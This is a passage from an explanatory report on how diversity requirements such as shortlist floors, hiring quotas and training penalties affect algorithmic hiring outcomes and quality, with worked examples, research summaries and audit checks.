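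The researchers compared the complementary algorithm with six alternatives in simulated hiring rounds, where the second language model stood in for the manager. The simulations used the applicants' actual predicted scores rather than assuming that men and women were equally good or that managers were unbiased. The complementary algorithm led to the highest share of women among the hires, ahead of both an ordinary equal shortlist and a version that narrowed the gap in screening scores instead of manager ratings.

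Three common fairness constraints had little effect. Two of them require similar error rates for men and women, which the screening model already had. The third requires the shortlist to have the same share of women as the pool. It slightly reduced the number of women hired, because women in these firms had been passing the screen at a higher rate than men.

The complementary algorithm reduced the expected quality of hires very little, especially when neither the screen nor the manager was good at judging quality. This finding is less certain than the one about diversity. The firms' records did not include job performance, so the researchers generated each applicant's "true quality" at random, with an assumed correlation to the scores and ratings.

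All these results come from counterfactual simulations, which estimate what would have happened under a different rule. The study did not test the algorithm on live applicants, and real managers might change their behaviour in response to it. Parasurama and Ipeirotis acknowledge that a manager who knows the software balances the shortlist may start to discount the women on it. The algorithm can also narrow the gap in ratings by leaving out men whom the manager would have rated highly, so an employer should check that the gap closes because stronger women reach the shortlist.

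The choice of training data also affects θ. Vendors usually train screening software on recruiters' past decisions, because those records are plentiful. Training on managers' decisions would raise θ and undo much of the benefit of a balanced shortlist, though a vendor might well advertise it as an improvement. Parasurama and Ipeirotis suggest training on job performance while penalising similarity to the manager's ratings, but few employers have enough performance data to do this well.

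### When CVs reveal less about one group

In Parasurama and Ipeirotis's basic model, women lose ground after the shortlist because fewer of them apply. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when two groups are equally large and equally good. In their model, an employer sees a score based on a candidate's CV and then learns the candidate's value at interview:

value = CV score + what the interview adds

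Candidates' values have the same distribution in both groups, *m* and *w*, but CV scores vary more in group *m*, and the interview adds more information about group *w*. In the paper's simulations, the CV accounts for 60% of the variation in value for *m* and 40% for *w*. An employer that could interview everyone would hire equally from both groups.

When the employer interviews few candidates, meeting the requirement on the shortlist does not ensure that the hires meet it too. Suppose the employer interviews the top 3% of each group by CV score and hires the best third of them. With the paper's numbers, the *m* interviewees have an average expected value of about 5.6 and the *w* interviewees about 4.5, on a scale where the whole population averages zero. The employer then finds some excellent people from *w* in the interviews, but too few to close the gap, so only about 40% of the hires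 come from *w*.

A rule requiring equal interviews has an effect only when the employer conducts few interviews per job. Such an employer prefers the safer candidates from *m*, so the rule increases hiring from *w*, though not to half of the jobs. An employer with more interviews per job, above about four in the simulations, can take more chances and already interviews more people from *w* than from *m*. The rule then changes nothing, and *w* can still get fewer than half of the jobs.

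Candidates from *w* just below the old cut-off gain an interview, and candidates from *m* just above it lose theirs. Strong candidates from both groups also benefit from weaker competition, because the *m* candidates who lose their interviews were more likely to get the job than the *w* candidates who replace them.

In the second half of the paper, two employers compete, every candidate prefers the same one, and only that employer adopts the rule. The preferred employer then interviews more borderline *w* candidates and fewer borderline *m* candidates. The other employer expects to lose some of those *w* candidates to its rival, so it interviews the *m* candidates whom the rival has dropped. As a result, it can hire fewer people from *w*, and in some simulations the total number of *w* hires across both employers also falls. Some borderline *w* candidates are worse off because they swap an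 interview at an employer that might have hired them for one at an employer that probably will not.

The findings imply that rules adopted by only the leading employers in an industry can harm the people they are meant to help, and that equal interviews are a poor measure of success. How far this applies to a real employer depends on the assumption that CVs are less informative about one group. The paper supports this assumption with research on test scores, which vary more among men and are more predictive for richer students. If CVs were equally informative about both groups, equal interviews would lead to equal hires in this model. An employer could test the assumption by checking whether its screening scores predict interview results equally well in each group. If they do not, a better test for the group with less informative CVs would address the cause.

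Both models show that a fall in a group's share between interview and hire is poor evidence of bias on its own. They don't show that bias is unimportant in football or law, because both exclude it by design, at least in their main results, to isolate other effects.

### Moving the requirement to the final hire

A requirement on the hires has a more certain effect than one on the shortlist, but it usually lowers quality more. In the earlier example of the manager who agrees with the algorithm, requiring at least one of the two hires to come from group B means that the manager hires the applicants with scores of 92 and 83 instead of 92 and 88, a quality loss of 5. The floor on the shortlist avoided this loss only because it didn't change who was hired.

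The NFL has tried both. In 2022 it began requiring every team to employ a woman or a minority coach as an offensive assistant, and offered to refund up to half the salary, according to PolitiFact. Every team that complied had such a coach, but it is less clear that the mandate led to anything further. Andscape's *Roger Goodell’s best efforts can’t overcome NFL owners’ disinterest* argues that neither this mandate nor the wider interview rules changed whom owners chose as head coach, although four years is a short time for an assistant to rise that far. The league has since ended the mandate, according to Pro Football Rumors' *Florida AG Subpoenas NFL Over Rooney Rule* (2026).

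The league also attaches a reward to some final hires. A team that loses a minority coach or executive to another team's top job receives extra third-round draft picks. VAVEL's *How NFL Teams Earn Extra Third Round Draft Picks Under Rooney Rule* (2026) describes this reward as still in force in December. It resembles the flat bonus in a selection algorithm, except that the team making the hire gets nothing. Teams therefore have a reason to develop minority staff, but the reward gives them none to hire those staff as head coaches.

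Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, objects to both kinds of requirement. In a March 2026 letter quoted in ClickOrlando's *It must stop Florida AG threatens NFL over civil rights violations* (2026), he complained that the interview rule reserves opportunities by race and that the assistant mandate left some applicants "guaranteed employment for certain positions". The second complaint is harder to answer because an employer can often add an interview so that nobody loses one, but it can rarely add a job, so a floor on hires usually takes a job from someone. Bloomberg Government's *NFL Must Double Down on Fighting Florida’s Rooney Rule Stance*, a commentary that defends the interview rule, concedes that the assistant mandate looks like a quota.

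According to Maaddi (2026), in *Florida issues subpoena to the NFL over the Rooney Rule*, the NFL replied that the interview rule sets no hiring quota and does not permit clubs to consider race or sex when they hire. In a second letter, however, Uthmeier (2026) pointed out that an earlier version of the NFL's *The Rooney Rule* page gave the aim as to "increase the number of minorities hired". The league changed that wording after the first letter. The earlier stated aim is a problem for anyone who argues that interview rules have nothing to do with hiring decisions. An interview rule that works will change who gets hired. A rule that changed no hires would be hard to justify to the people who spend time on the interviews. The best defence is that the rule lets a manager discover good candidates and then judge everyone by the same standard, which a floor on hires does not allow.

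There is some theoretical support for setting the requirement on the shortlist. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Kim and colleagues in which a rule at the first stage works better than one at the second. In that model, the employer underestimates the minority group and pays a fixed cost for each candidate instead of having a fixed number of interviews. If good candidates never reach an interview because the screen undervalues them, a floor on the shortlist addresses the problem directly.

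For most employers, the shortlist is the better place to start, provided they also record what happens afterwards. If a group's share falls sharply between shortlist and hire, the employer can compare screening scores with managers' ratings. If the two agree closely, the employer can add interviews or use a screen that measures something managers don't already look for. If they differ and the share still falls, the employer should examine how managers conduct and score interviews. A floor on hires makes most sense where the law sets one, as Norway does for company boards, or where the job itself requires someone from the group.

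## What requirements do to the quality of those selected

The simplest argument against diversity requirements is that they rule out some of the selections an algorithm could have made and add no new ones. The best remaining selection can equal the best overall but can't beat it. If scores measure quality accurately, a requirement that changes who is selected will therefore lower total quality unless there is an exact tie. The size of the loss depends on the pool. If the scores are inaccurate, the requirement may not lower quality at all.

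### How much is lost when the scores are right

Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and an employer selects the top 10% of the whole pool. If the group averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations (*d* = 0.5), a single cut-off selects about 14% of the higher-scoring group and 6% of the other. Requiring equal selection rates lowers the average score of the people selected by about 0.05 standard deviations. If *d* is 1, the loss is about 0.20. Doubling the gap between the groups roughly quadruples the loss, because the employer has to replace more people and the score difference between each person and their replacement is larger.

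With a validity of 0.3, the two losses are only about 0.02 and 0.06 standard deviations of job performance. But these are averages, and the gap is larger at the cut-off. When *d* is 0.5, the last person selected from one group scores half a standard deviation below the last person selected from the other, and the rejected applicants who score between them have a real complaint.

### The price of fairness

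Computer scientists often express the loss as the "price of fairness", the share of the best possible result that is lost by meeting a requirement. This share is 2.6% in the ten-applicant example with a floor of two places for group B, and 4.3% in Zehlike and colleagues' university example.

These percentages depend on where the scale starts. If a vendor subtracted 60 from every score in the ten-applicant example, the total would be 108 without the floor and 99 with it, and the price of fairness would be 8.3% for the same swap. The measure is meaningful only when zero on the scale represents a real absence, such as no profit or no output.

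Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, define the price as the worst that can happen:

price of fairness = the largest value, over all possible cases, of 1 − (best result that meets the requirement ÷ best result without it)

Their main example is a lender that profits when a borrower repays and loses money when one defaults. Repaying raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. After the loans, the two groups' average scores must differ by at most α. For a single round of lending, Jabbari and Wang prove that the price is at least 1 − O(α), so it approaches 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero. This can happen even when the groups' scores are almost identical, provided the lender refuses loans that would probably both lose money and lower the borrower's score.

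Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the same average score. Ten people in group A are good credit risks, and nobody else in either group is. Each loan to one of the ten raises that person's score by one point, and so raises group A's average by 0.001. If the two averages may differ by at most 0.001, the lender can make only one of its ten profitable loans and loses 90% of the possible profit.

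Over many rounds, a requirement may reduce a lender's profit only slightly, because loans that lose money at first can raise borrowers' scores. Suppose the lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when one defaults, and the borrower's score rises by one point after a repayment and falls by one after a default. A loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses the lender 0.5 on average but raises the borrower's score by an average of 0.4 points. After several loans, that person's chance of repaying may pass 80%, and the lender starts to profit. Jabbari and Wang show that simple policies of this kind can close the gap between groups with little loss to the lender in the long run.

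The overall loss in quality is small only if being selected improves people on average, the process lasts long enough for later gains to offset the early losses, and whoever bears those losses shares in the gains. An employer that trains its recruits and keeps them for years might meet all three conditions, but a vendor that screens applicants once for each client would not. The bounds also concern a gap in average scores after selection, so they do not carry over directly to a floor on the places a group receives.

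### Scores that understate one group

The calculation holds only if the scores are accurate. In the ten-applicant example, if the algorithm gives everyone in group B less than about 89% of the score they deserve, the floor raises true quality because the B applicant who gains a place is better than the A applicant who loses one.

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) derives the general condition under which reserving a place improves a shortlist. A committee picks two finalists from *n* applicants in group Y and α*n* in a smaller group X. Potential follows the same power law in both groups, so a few people have far more of it than the rest. The chance that someone's potential exceeds *t* is *t* to the power −(1 + δ), so a smaller δ makes very high potential more common. The committee judges the potential of Y applicants correctly but divides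 that of every X applicant by a bias factor, β.

A reserved place changes the result only if both finalists would otherwise have come from Y. The best X applicant then replaces the second-best Y applicant. In the extreme case, where the committee ranks every Y applicant above every X applicant, the rule raises expected quality when

α^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1+δ)

The left side is the value of the best X applicant and the right side is the value of the second-best Y applicant, both as fractions of the best Y applicant's value. When δ is 1, the condition is that α exceeds 0.25. With 100 applicants from Y, the second best is worth 8.9 on average. The best of 36 applicants from X is worth 10.7, so the rule gains 1.8, but with 16 applicants from X the best is worth 7.1 and the rule loses 1.7.

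Real committees are rarely this biased, so the next table shows what Kleinberg and Raghavan's formulas give for milder bias, with two groups of equal size and δ = 1.

| Share of X applicants' true value that the committee sees | Searches in which the rule changes a finalist | Chance that the new finalist is better | Average change in the value of that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 25% | 0% | −34% |
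| Half | 64% | 61% | +5% |
| A third | 81% | 69% | +27% |
| None | 100% | 75% | +100% |

In the first row, the employer assumes a bias that doesn't exist. The rule changes the result in a quarter of searches, always for the worse, and lowers the value of the affected place by a third.

The bias also has to be large before the rule raises quality. If the groups are equal in size, the committee has to value X applicants at less than about 54% of their true value. The threshold drops to 35% if there are half as many X applicants as Y applicants, and to 21% if there are 36 X applicants per 100 Y applicants. At 25 per 100 or fewer, no amount of bias is enough. So in this model, a reserved place is least likely to raise quality when it is for a small group, and small groups are the ones that most often get one. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if the rule helps with *k* finalists, it helps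 with *k* + 1, so a longer shortlist makes the rule safer.

Much of this severity comes from the power law, which describes citations or book sales better than it describes most jobs. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when potential has an upper limit, a reserved place helps in any large enough pool, provided the groups are the same size, there are two finalists, and the bias keeps every X applicant's perceived value below the top of the scale. The gain may be tiny because the best people in a large pool are all close to the limit.

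The more serious difficulty is knowing whether the bias exists. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate it from past decisions. Suppose a committee made 20 hires from pools with half as many X applicants as Y applicants, and chose two from X. An unbiased committee would have chosen about seven on average. With a δ of 1, the best estimate of β is 2.1. But the method assumes that the groups are equally good. An unbiased committee that saw weaker applicants from X could have made the same choices, so a gap in selection rates is not enough to show that a committee was biased.

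Later papers extend the model. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) covers people who face bias for belonging to more than one group, and argues for floors on combinations of groups. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) looks at repeated selections, in which a panel's bias might shrink as it sees how good the people it used to overlook are. If it does, a rule that slightly lowers the quality of those selected at first could raise it by more later. A scoring algorithm, however, changes only if someone retrains it on the new results.

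### Scores that are noisier for one group

Scores that are right on average for both groups can still mislead if they contain more random error for one group than the other. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, give two reasons this might happen: some groups' test results vary more, and assessors have less experience judging some groups.

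Suppose true quality has the same normal distribution in groups A and B, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. B's scores are exact, while A's contain random error with a standard deviation of 1. The groups are the same size, and the employer selects 10% of the pool.

| Rule | A's selection rate | B's selection rate | Average true quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 13.8% | 6.2% | 1.39 |
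| One cut-off, adjusted to meet the four-fifths rule | 11.1% | 8.9% | 1.47 |
| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 1.50 |
| Scores corrected for error, then one cut-off | 6.2% | 13.8% | 1.53 |

With a single cut-off, random error pushes many ordinary A applicants above the line. Equal selection rates remove the lowest-scoring of them and admit more people from B, whose scores are reliable. Emelianov and colleagues prove that if the groups are equally good and the scores are unbiased, equal rates always raise average quality compared with a single cut-off, unless the employer selects exactly half the pool. The four-fifths rule and milder versions of it never lower quality.

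When an employer selects less than half of the pool, requiring equal selection rates takes places away from the group whose scores are noisier. If that group is the minority, perhaps because the employer has little experience judging its members, the rule reduces the number of minority applicants selected.

The result reverses when the employer corrects for the error by moving uncertain scores closer to the group's average. The noisier group then gets fewer places, and requiring equal selection rates gives it more but lowers the quality of those selected, from 1.53 to 1.50 in the example. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) prove this and put a limit on the loss in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. They advise policymakers to find out first whether the decision-maker makes this correction. An employer that adds up raw test marks does not. A model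 trained to predict performance probably comes closer to doing so, because training already pulls predictions towards the average when the information is poor. Equal rates may therefore improve quality less often in modern hiring software than in traditional testing.

The gains are also modest at realistic levels of error. Some of the 2020 simulations show improvements of up to 40%, but the main ones use errors with a standard deviation of 3 for one group and 0.2 for the other, which correspond to validities of 0.32 and 0.98. No hiring test has a validity close to 0.98. With validities of 0.4 and 0.5, equal rates would raise the average quality in the example only from 0.77 to 0.79.

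Emelianov and colleagues also used the marks of 384,977 students in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam. They treated the marks as true quality and added artificial error, with up to ten times as much for women as for men. When the error was much larger for women, equal selection rates raised the quality of a small selection by up to 30%, and would have done so by reducing the number of women selected. When the error was the same for both sexes, equal rates lowered quality by about 2%, because more men had very high marks. Because the error was artificial, the experiment can't show how common unequal error is.

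In a two-stage process, where an interview reveals true quality, shortlisting groups at equal rates improves the quality of those hired if the shortlist is not much larger than the number of jobs or if it includes more than half the pool. For shortlists between these sizes, equal rates can lower quality, though never by more than 2% in the simulations. None of these models allows for applicants who change their behaviour in response to the rule. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) set out to model such applicants in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*.

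### Learning about unfamiliar applicants

A third problem is that an algorithm may have too little data on some kinds of applicant because the employer has rarely interviewed them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied this in *Hiring as Exploration*, using 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

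The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. The first was ordinary prediction. It learned from past interviews which applicants the company would hire, then chose those with the highest predicted chance. The second, exploration, gave extra credit for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the training data. An unusual applicant with a moderate prediction can therefore rank above a familiar one with a slightly better prediction, and the outcome of the interview gives the model new information. Both algorithms started with the applications from before 2018, then chose from the 39,947 that followed, adding new results after every 100 applicants.

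Li and colleagues measured quality by hiring yield, the share of people interviewed who receive and accept an offer. Nobody knows whether applicants whom an algorithm chose but the recruiters had rejected would have been hired. They dealt with this problem in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people the company had interviewed. They compared the half of this group that the prediction model ranked highest with the half that the recruiters ranked highest. The company had hired about 17% of the people who were only in the model's top half and 7% of those who were only in the recruiters' top half.

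The second approach used interviewed applicants to represent similar ones who were not interviewed. If people with a certain profile had a one in twenty chance of an interview, each one interviewed counts twenty times. This works only if the data include everything important that recruiters saw. That is plausible here, because recruiters never met the applicants and worked from standardised online forms. The table below shows the resulting yields.

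The third comparison relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient one. Among these borderline applicants, 8.5% of those the exploration model scored highly were hired, compared with 6.3% of those it scored low. The difference is in the same direction as before, but well within the margin of error. The comparison is also much less stark, because it is between two halves of the borderline group.

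| Method | Black and Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated hiring yield |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction | 4.2% | 32% |
| Prediction with a quota | Close to the pool's 13% | About 10% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Ordinary prediction tripled the recruiters' yield but more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. Exploration did far better than the recruiters on both yield and diversity, so the recruiters could have improved quality without giving up diversity, though the first two rows alone might suggest otherwise. They were often choosing weaker applicants over stronger ones from the same group. Both algorithms also chose more women than the recruiters did.

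The exploration model used applicants' race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, which would be a legal problem in the United States. Without those inputs, 14% of the applicants it selected were Black or Hispanic, still a larger share than among those the recruiters interviewed, and the yield fell only slightly.

Nobody has yet shown that the people chosen would have done the job better. Hiring yield measures whether the company wanted someone and whether that person accepted, so any bias in the interviews carries over into it. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. In that small and unrepresentative group, people whom the recruiters would have favoured were less likely to get top ratings. High scores from the algorithms went with slightly better ratings or more promotions, though the link was often not statistically significant. The study was also a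 reconstruction from records, and the algorithms could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed.

### Why the quota did worse

The quota in the study was a hard constraint on the prediction model, which had to match the mix of people it chose to the mix of applicants in every batch of 100. Li and colleagues believe the timing caused the loss in quality. The model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, whether the batch contained several excellent ones or none. The exploration model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants overall, but the number varied with who applied.

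This is the familiar weakness of a fixed quota in rolling recruitment, but it can't explain the whole drop. The company interviewed about six people in every 100, so the quota affected about one place in six. If the other five places had kept the 32% yield of ordinary prediction, the overall yield would have been about 27% even if none of the people in the affected places would have been hired. For it to fall to 10%, the other places must have gone to weaker applicants as well. The quota also fixed the numbers of white and Asian applicants in each batch, which may explain part of the drop. Estimates based on so few interviews are uncertain.

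The comparison is therefore evidence against exact quotas in small batches, but much weaker evidence about other requirements. The study did not test a floor that applies over a whole year or a penalty for each missing place, either of which would have let the model fill places from a later, better batch.

Exploration also doesn't guarantee representation. In one simulation, Li and colleagues steadily raised the quality of Black applicants during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. The exploration model detected the change much sooner than ordinary prediction, which rarely selected Black applicants and so gained little data about them. When the researchers instead lowered the quality of minority applicants, the exploration model selected far fewer of them. That is a strength if only quality matters, but an employer with a legal minimum would still need a floor.

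### What real quotas have done

Field studies of quotas avoid some of these problems because people actually received the places. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which temporary affirmative action produced lasting gains in minority representation, as one would expect if employers had learned about the people they hired. Quality rises in some settings and falls in others.

The best-known favourable result comes from Sweden, where the Social Democratic Party in 1993 required its local branches to alternate men and women on their candidate lists. Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017), in *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*, used records from 290 municipalities and measured politicians' competence by comparing their earnings with those of similar people. For each additional ten percentage points by which the quota raised the share of women, the share of competent men rose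 by about three points. The researchers think that mediocre male leaders, who had protected themselves by choosing weak colleagues, resigned. An algorithm has no position to protect, so this result is weak evidence about scoring. It may be more relevant to managers who choose from a shortlist.

Researchers disagree about the effects of Norway's quota for women on company boards. Only 9% of directors were women in 2003, and the law required 40%. *The Changing of the Boards* (Ahern and Dittmar, 2012) compared companies that had to change their boards a lot with those that already had some women. It found that share prices fell by about 3.5% on the announcement at companies with no women directors, that company value fell substantially over the following years, and that the new boards were younger and less experienced. *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* (Eckbo,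 Nygaard and Thorburn, 2022) re-examined the evidence, allowing for the tendency of share prices to move together, and found no effect distinguishable from zero. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand, Black and colleagues, 2019) found that the women appointed after the reform were better qualified than those appointed before it. The law forced a large, rapid change in a job with few experienced women, so it is a useful warning for senior recruitment but a poor guide to a graduate scheme with thousands of applicants.

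Indian public employment is closer to automated hiring, since it involves large numbers of applicants, exam scores and floors set by law. *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?* (Deshpande and Weisskopf, 2014) used Indian Railways records from 1980 to 2002 to compare productivity across regions and years with different shares of employees from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. It found no sign that a higher share lowered productivity, and in senior grades a higher share was associated with slightly higher productivity. The regions may have differed in other ways, and a whole region's output is a blunt measure of how well individuals work. Still, critics who expect a serious loss would have to explain why the study found none.

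*Affirmative Action in Education* (Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan, 2010) studied applicants to Indian engineering colleges who scored near the admission cut-offs, which differed for upper and lower castes. Lower-caste students who got in with much lower exam scores earned considerably more as a result, so they were prepared enough to benefit. But the upper-caste applicants they displaced would have gained nearly twice as much in earnings. The policy moved opportunities to poorer people but reduced total earnings. The study is more relevant to apprenticeships than to experienced hires, because a college creates part of its students' later value, whereas an employer mostly buys skills that already exist.

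### How much depends on the measure of merit

In the Norwegian studies, the law's apparent effect on quality depends heavily on the measure chosen. The law appears harmful if merit means years of board experience, but its results look encouraging if merit means the qualifications of the women appointed. Its estimated effect on share prices depends on the statistical method. In Li and colleagues' study, ordinary prediction has a slightly higher hiring yield than exploration, but there are too few performance records to rank the two on job performance.

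When both sides accept the same measure as accurate, they have few facts left to dispute. A binding requirement lowers quality by an amount that depends mainly on the gap between the groups and the number of places it changes. Most of the argument about "diversity versus merit" is therefore about whether the scores understate or misjudge one group. Answering that question for a given company requires evidence on the job performance of people from different groups who had similar scores. Selection rates don't provide this evidence, and few employers have it, partly because they can't see how the people they rejected would have performed.

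Even perfect data on candidates' quality would not resolve all of the disagreement, because some people would still disagree about whether to make the trade-off after learning how large it is. A supporter may accept a small loss of quality to have a police force that resembles the city it serves. An opponent may object to choosing people by race even where it would improve quality.

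## Checking the result for fairness and for failure

A system can meet its diversity requirement and still turn away strong applicants from the group it should help, or fill that group's places with people who don't belong to it. An employer can look for such failures with six checks, which work best when run on past applicants, before the system has affected anyone new.

### List who gains and who loses a place

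The employer first runs the system on the same pool with and without the requirement and lists everyone whose result changes. In the ten-applicant example with a floor of two places for group B, the B applicant who scored 76 gains a place and the A applicant who scored 85 loses one. Under a floor on groups that don't overlap, everyone who loses a place should be among the other group's lowest scorers above the old cut-off, and any other result means the software has a fault.

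People disagree about what the employer owes the applicant who scored 85. Critics of the floor point out that this applicant did better on the employer's own measure and lost the place because of a trait that nobody chooses. They add that this one person bears the burden of a goal that many people may support. Defenders answer that nobody is entitled to a job before the employer has chosen its criteria, and that employers often reward things besides predicted performance, such as military service. They also doubt that the applicant earned the whole nine-point lead if people in group B had fewer chances to prepare.

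*Preferential Hiring* (Thomson, 1973), a philosophy article about university jobs, defends preferences as a way to make amends for past exclusion. Thomson accepts that the young white men who miss out on jobs did not exclude anyone themselves, but argues that they have benefited from the exclusion. In a reply the following year, Robert Simon objected that such preferences compensate the best-qualified members of a group, who may have suffered least, and place the burden on whoever was next in line. This objection is hard to answer for a floor, which always selects B's highest scorers. It does not apply to the separate defence that the scores understate what B applicants can do.

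Whichever side is right, the employer can be honest about the rule by publishing it before applications open and telling rejected applicants, on request, if they lost the place because of it and by how many points. An employer that would be embarrassed to say this should reconsider the rule.

With a training penalty, the list of losers can include people from the group that the penalty should help. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best trade-off between performance and the impact ratio comes from ranking applicants by

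expected performance + λ × probability of belonging to the minority

where the model estimates the probability from everything except the label. Suppose λ is 10 and the cut-off was 78 without the penalty. A minority applicant with an expected performance of 80, whose profile suggests only a 20% chance of being from the minority, now scores 82. Another minority applicant with 76 and an 80% chance scores 84. If the new cut-off is 83, the second replaces the first. In one of the simulations, more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model selected lost their places once the impact ratio had to reach 0.7. An employer that looks only at the group's total would miss them.

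### Put a range around every impact ratio

An impact ratio from one pool depends partly on chance. A common formula for a 95% range multiplies and divides the ratio by e^(1.96 × SE), where

SE = √(1/s₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/s₂ − 1/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the numbers selected from each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who applied. The table keeps the original example's selection rates, 50% for A and 25% for B, but enlarges the pool.

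| Applicants | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.08 to 3.3 |
| 100 | 30 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0.5 | 0.28 to 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 300 of 600 | 100 of 400 | 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.60 |

The formula is only approximate for ten people, but the ratio is unstable in a group that small. Replacing one selected applicant from A with one from B changes the ratio from 0.5 against B to 0.67 against A. With 100 applicants, the employer can be fairly confident that the selection rates differ, but not that the ratio is below 0.8. Only a range entirely below 0.8 is a clear sign of failure. If the range includes 0.8, the employer needs more data, which it can get by combining several rounds of recruitment for the same job.

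Missing labels add a second kind of uncertainty, which a larger pool does not reduce. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculate how far they could move the result. If x people have no label, a group's selection rate must lie between

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Suppose an employer selects 150 of 300 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants did not report their group. If all 100 belonged to B, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27, depending on how many of them were selected. The employer can narrow this range because it knows how many it selected. If it selected 46, the ratio must lie between 0.71 and 1.11, depending on which of the 100 belonged to B and assuming A's rate is unchanged.

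### Look inside each group

Suppose an employer with ten places requires at least five women and at least five people from ethnic minorities. Selecting five white women and five minority men would meet both requirements, but no minority woman would get a place. The employer should therefore count the people selected from each combination of traits. If a combination has many applicants but none are selected, that is a sign of failure.

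Separate floors can also fail to correct biased scores. In the model of *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, an assessor multiplies a person's true value by a bias factor for each disadvantaged group the person belongs to. If the factor is 0.8 for women and 0.7 for minorities, a minority woman worth 90 appears to be worth 50, while a white woman worth 72 appears to be worth 58. An employer filling a floor for women would select the white woman first. The paper proves that under fairly general conditions no set of separate floors recovers all the value lost to bias. In one family of cases, the best separate floors reach only eight-ninths of it. Floors for each combination of groups, set close to that combination's share of the pool, recover nearly all of it, and the employer doesn't need to know how large the bias is.

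That result assumes that true value has the same distribution in every combination, and it works best when there are many places. Even a few traits can make 40 combinations, so an employer with ten vacancies cannot give each combination a place. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2020) develops an algorithm for such combinations but acknowledges a concern about dividing people into ever smaller groups. Most employers would do better to monitor all the combinations over a year or more and set floors only for large ones that keep losing out.

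Another failure is tokenism: interviewing or selecting someone to satisfy a count without giving them a real chance or a real role. The signs are that the group's members are always at the bottom of the shortlist, always leave at the next stage, or never exceed the minimum number. Aminian and colleagues suggest requirements that count only candidates above a chosen level of quality. If a floor of two counted only B applicants with at least 75 points, those with 83 and 76 would meet it. If the applicant with 76 withdrew, the hiring system would select the one with 72 under an ordinary floor, but would report a shortfall under this one.

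This kind of rule stops an employer from filling an interview quota with people it does not intend to hire. But it relies on the score more than an ordinary floor does. If the scores underrate candidates from group B, the threshold excludes some of the people the requirement should protect.

### Test whether equal scores mean equal performance

Differential prediction, or predictive bias, means that the same score goes with different average performance in different groups. The standard test fits this equation to people whose performance the employer has measured:

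performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

The group variable is 1 for minority employees and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ and b₃ are both close to zero, a given score predicts about the same performance in both groups. If b₂ is negative and b₃ is close to zero, minority employees perform worse than majority employees with the same score, so the model overrates them. If b₃ is not zero, the size of the error depends on the score.

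Rottman and colleagues ran this test on their teaching applicants before and after adding the diversity penalty. The table shows how far the model overrated each group relative to white teachers, in standard deviations of the performance rating.

| Penalty weight | Black | Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
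| 100 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Rottman and colleagues consider the differences at a weight of zero too small to matter. At a weight of 100, Black teachers' ratings were on average about 0.42 standard deviations below those of white teachers with the same score, close to the overall rating gap of 0.44. The two figures are close because the penalty removed the gap from the scores but not from the ratings.

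The test cannot show whether the ratings or the penalised scores are more accurate. To find out, a school could compare both with a measure that managers don't control, such as pupils' progress or outside assessors' marks for lessons.

Zhang and colleagues ran 4,320 simulations of penalised models. In 90% of them, adding the group label to the score predicted performance significantly better than the score alone, a sign of differential prediction. Differential prediction was worst when the employer selected one applicant in ten and required equal selection rates, and mildest when it selected eight in ten. A penalised model is therefore safer as a first screen than as a final choice. The simulations also showed that a very heavy penalty turns the score into little more than a guess at the group label, so adding the real label improves the prediction only slightly even though the bias is large.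 Auditors should therefore check b₂ and b₃ as well as the improvement in fit.

A floor does not change any scores, so it cannot cause differential prediction. The employer can instead compare the job performance of the people who gained places because of the floor with that of the lowest-scoring people selected from the other group. If the two sets perform equally well despite the gap in scores, the scores probably underpredict the performance of the group with the floor.

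### Test the group labels

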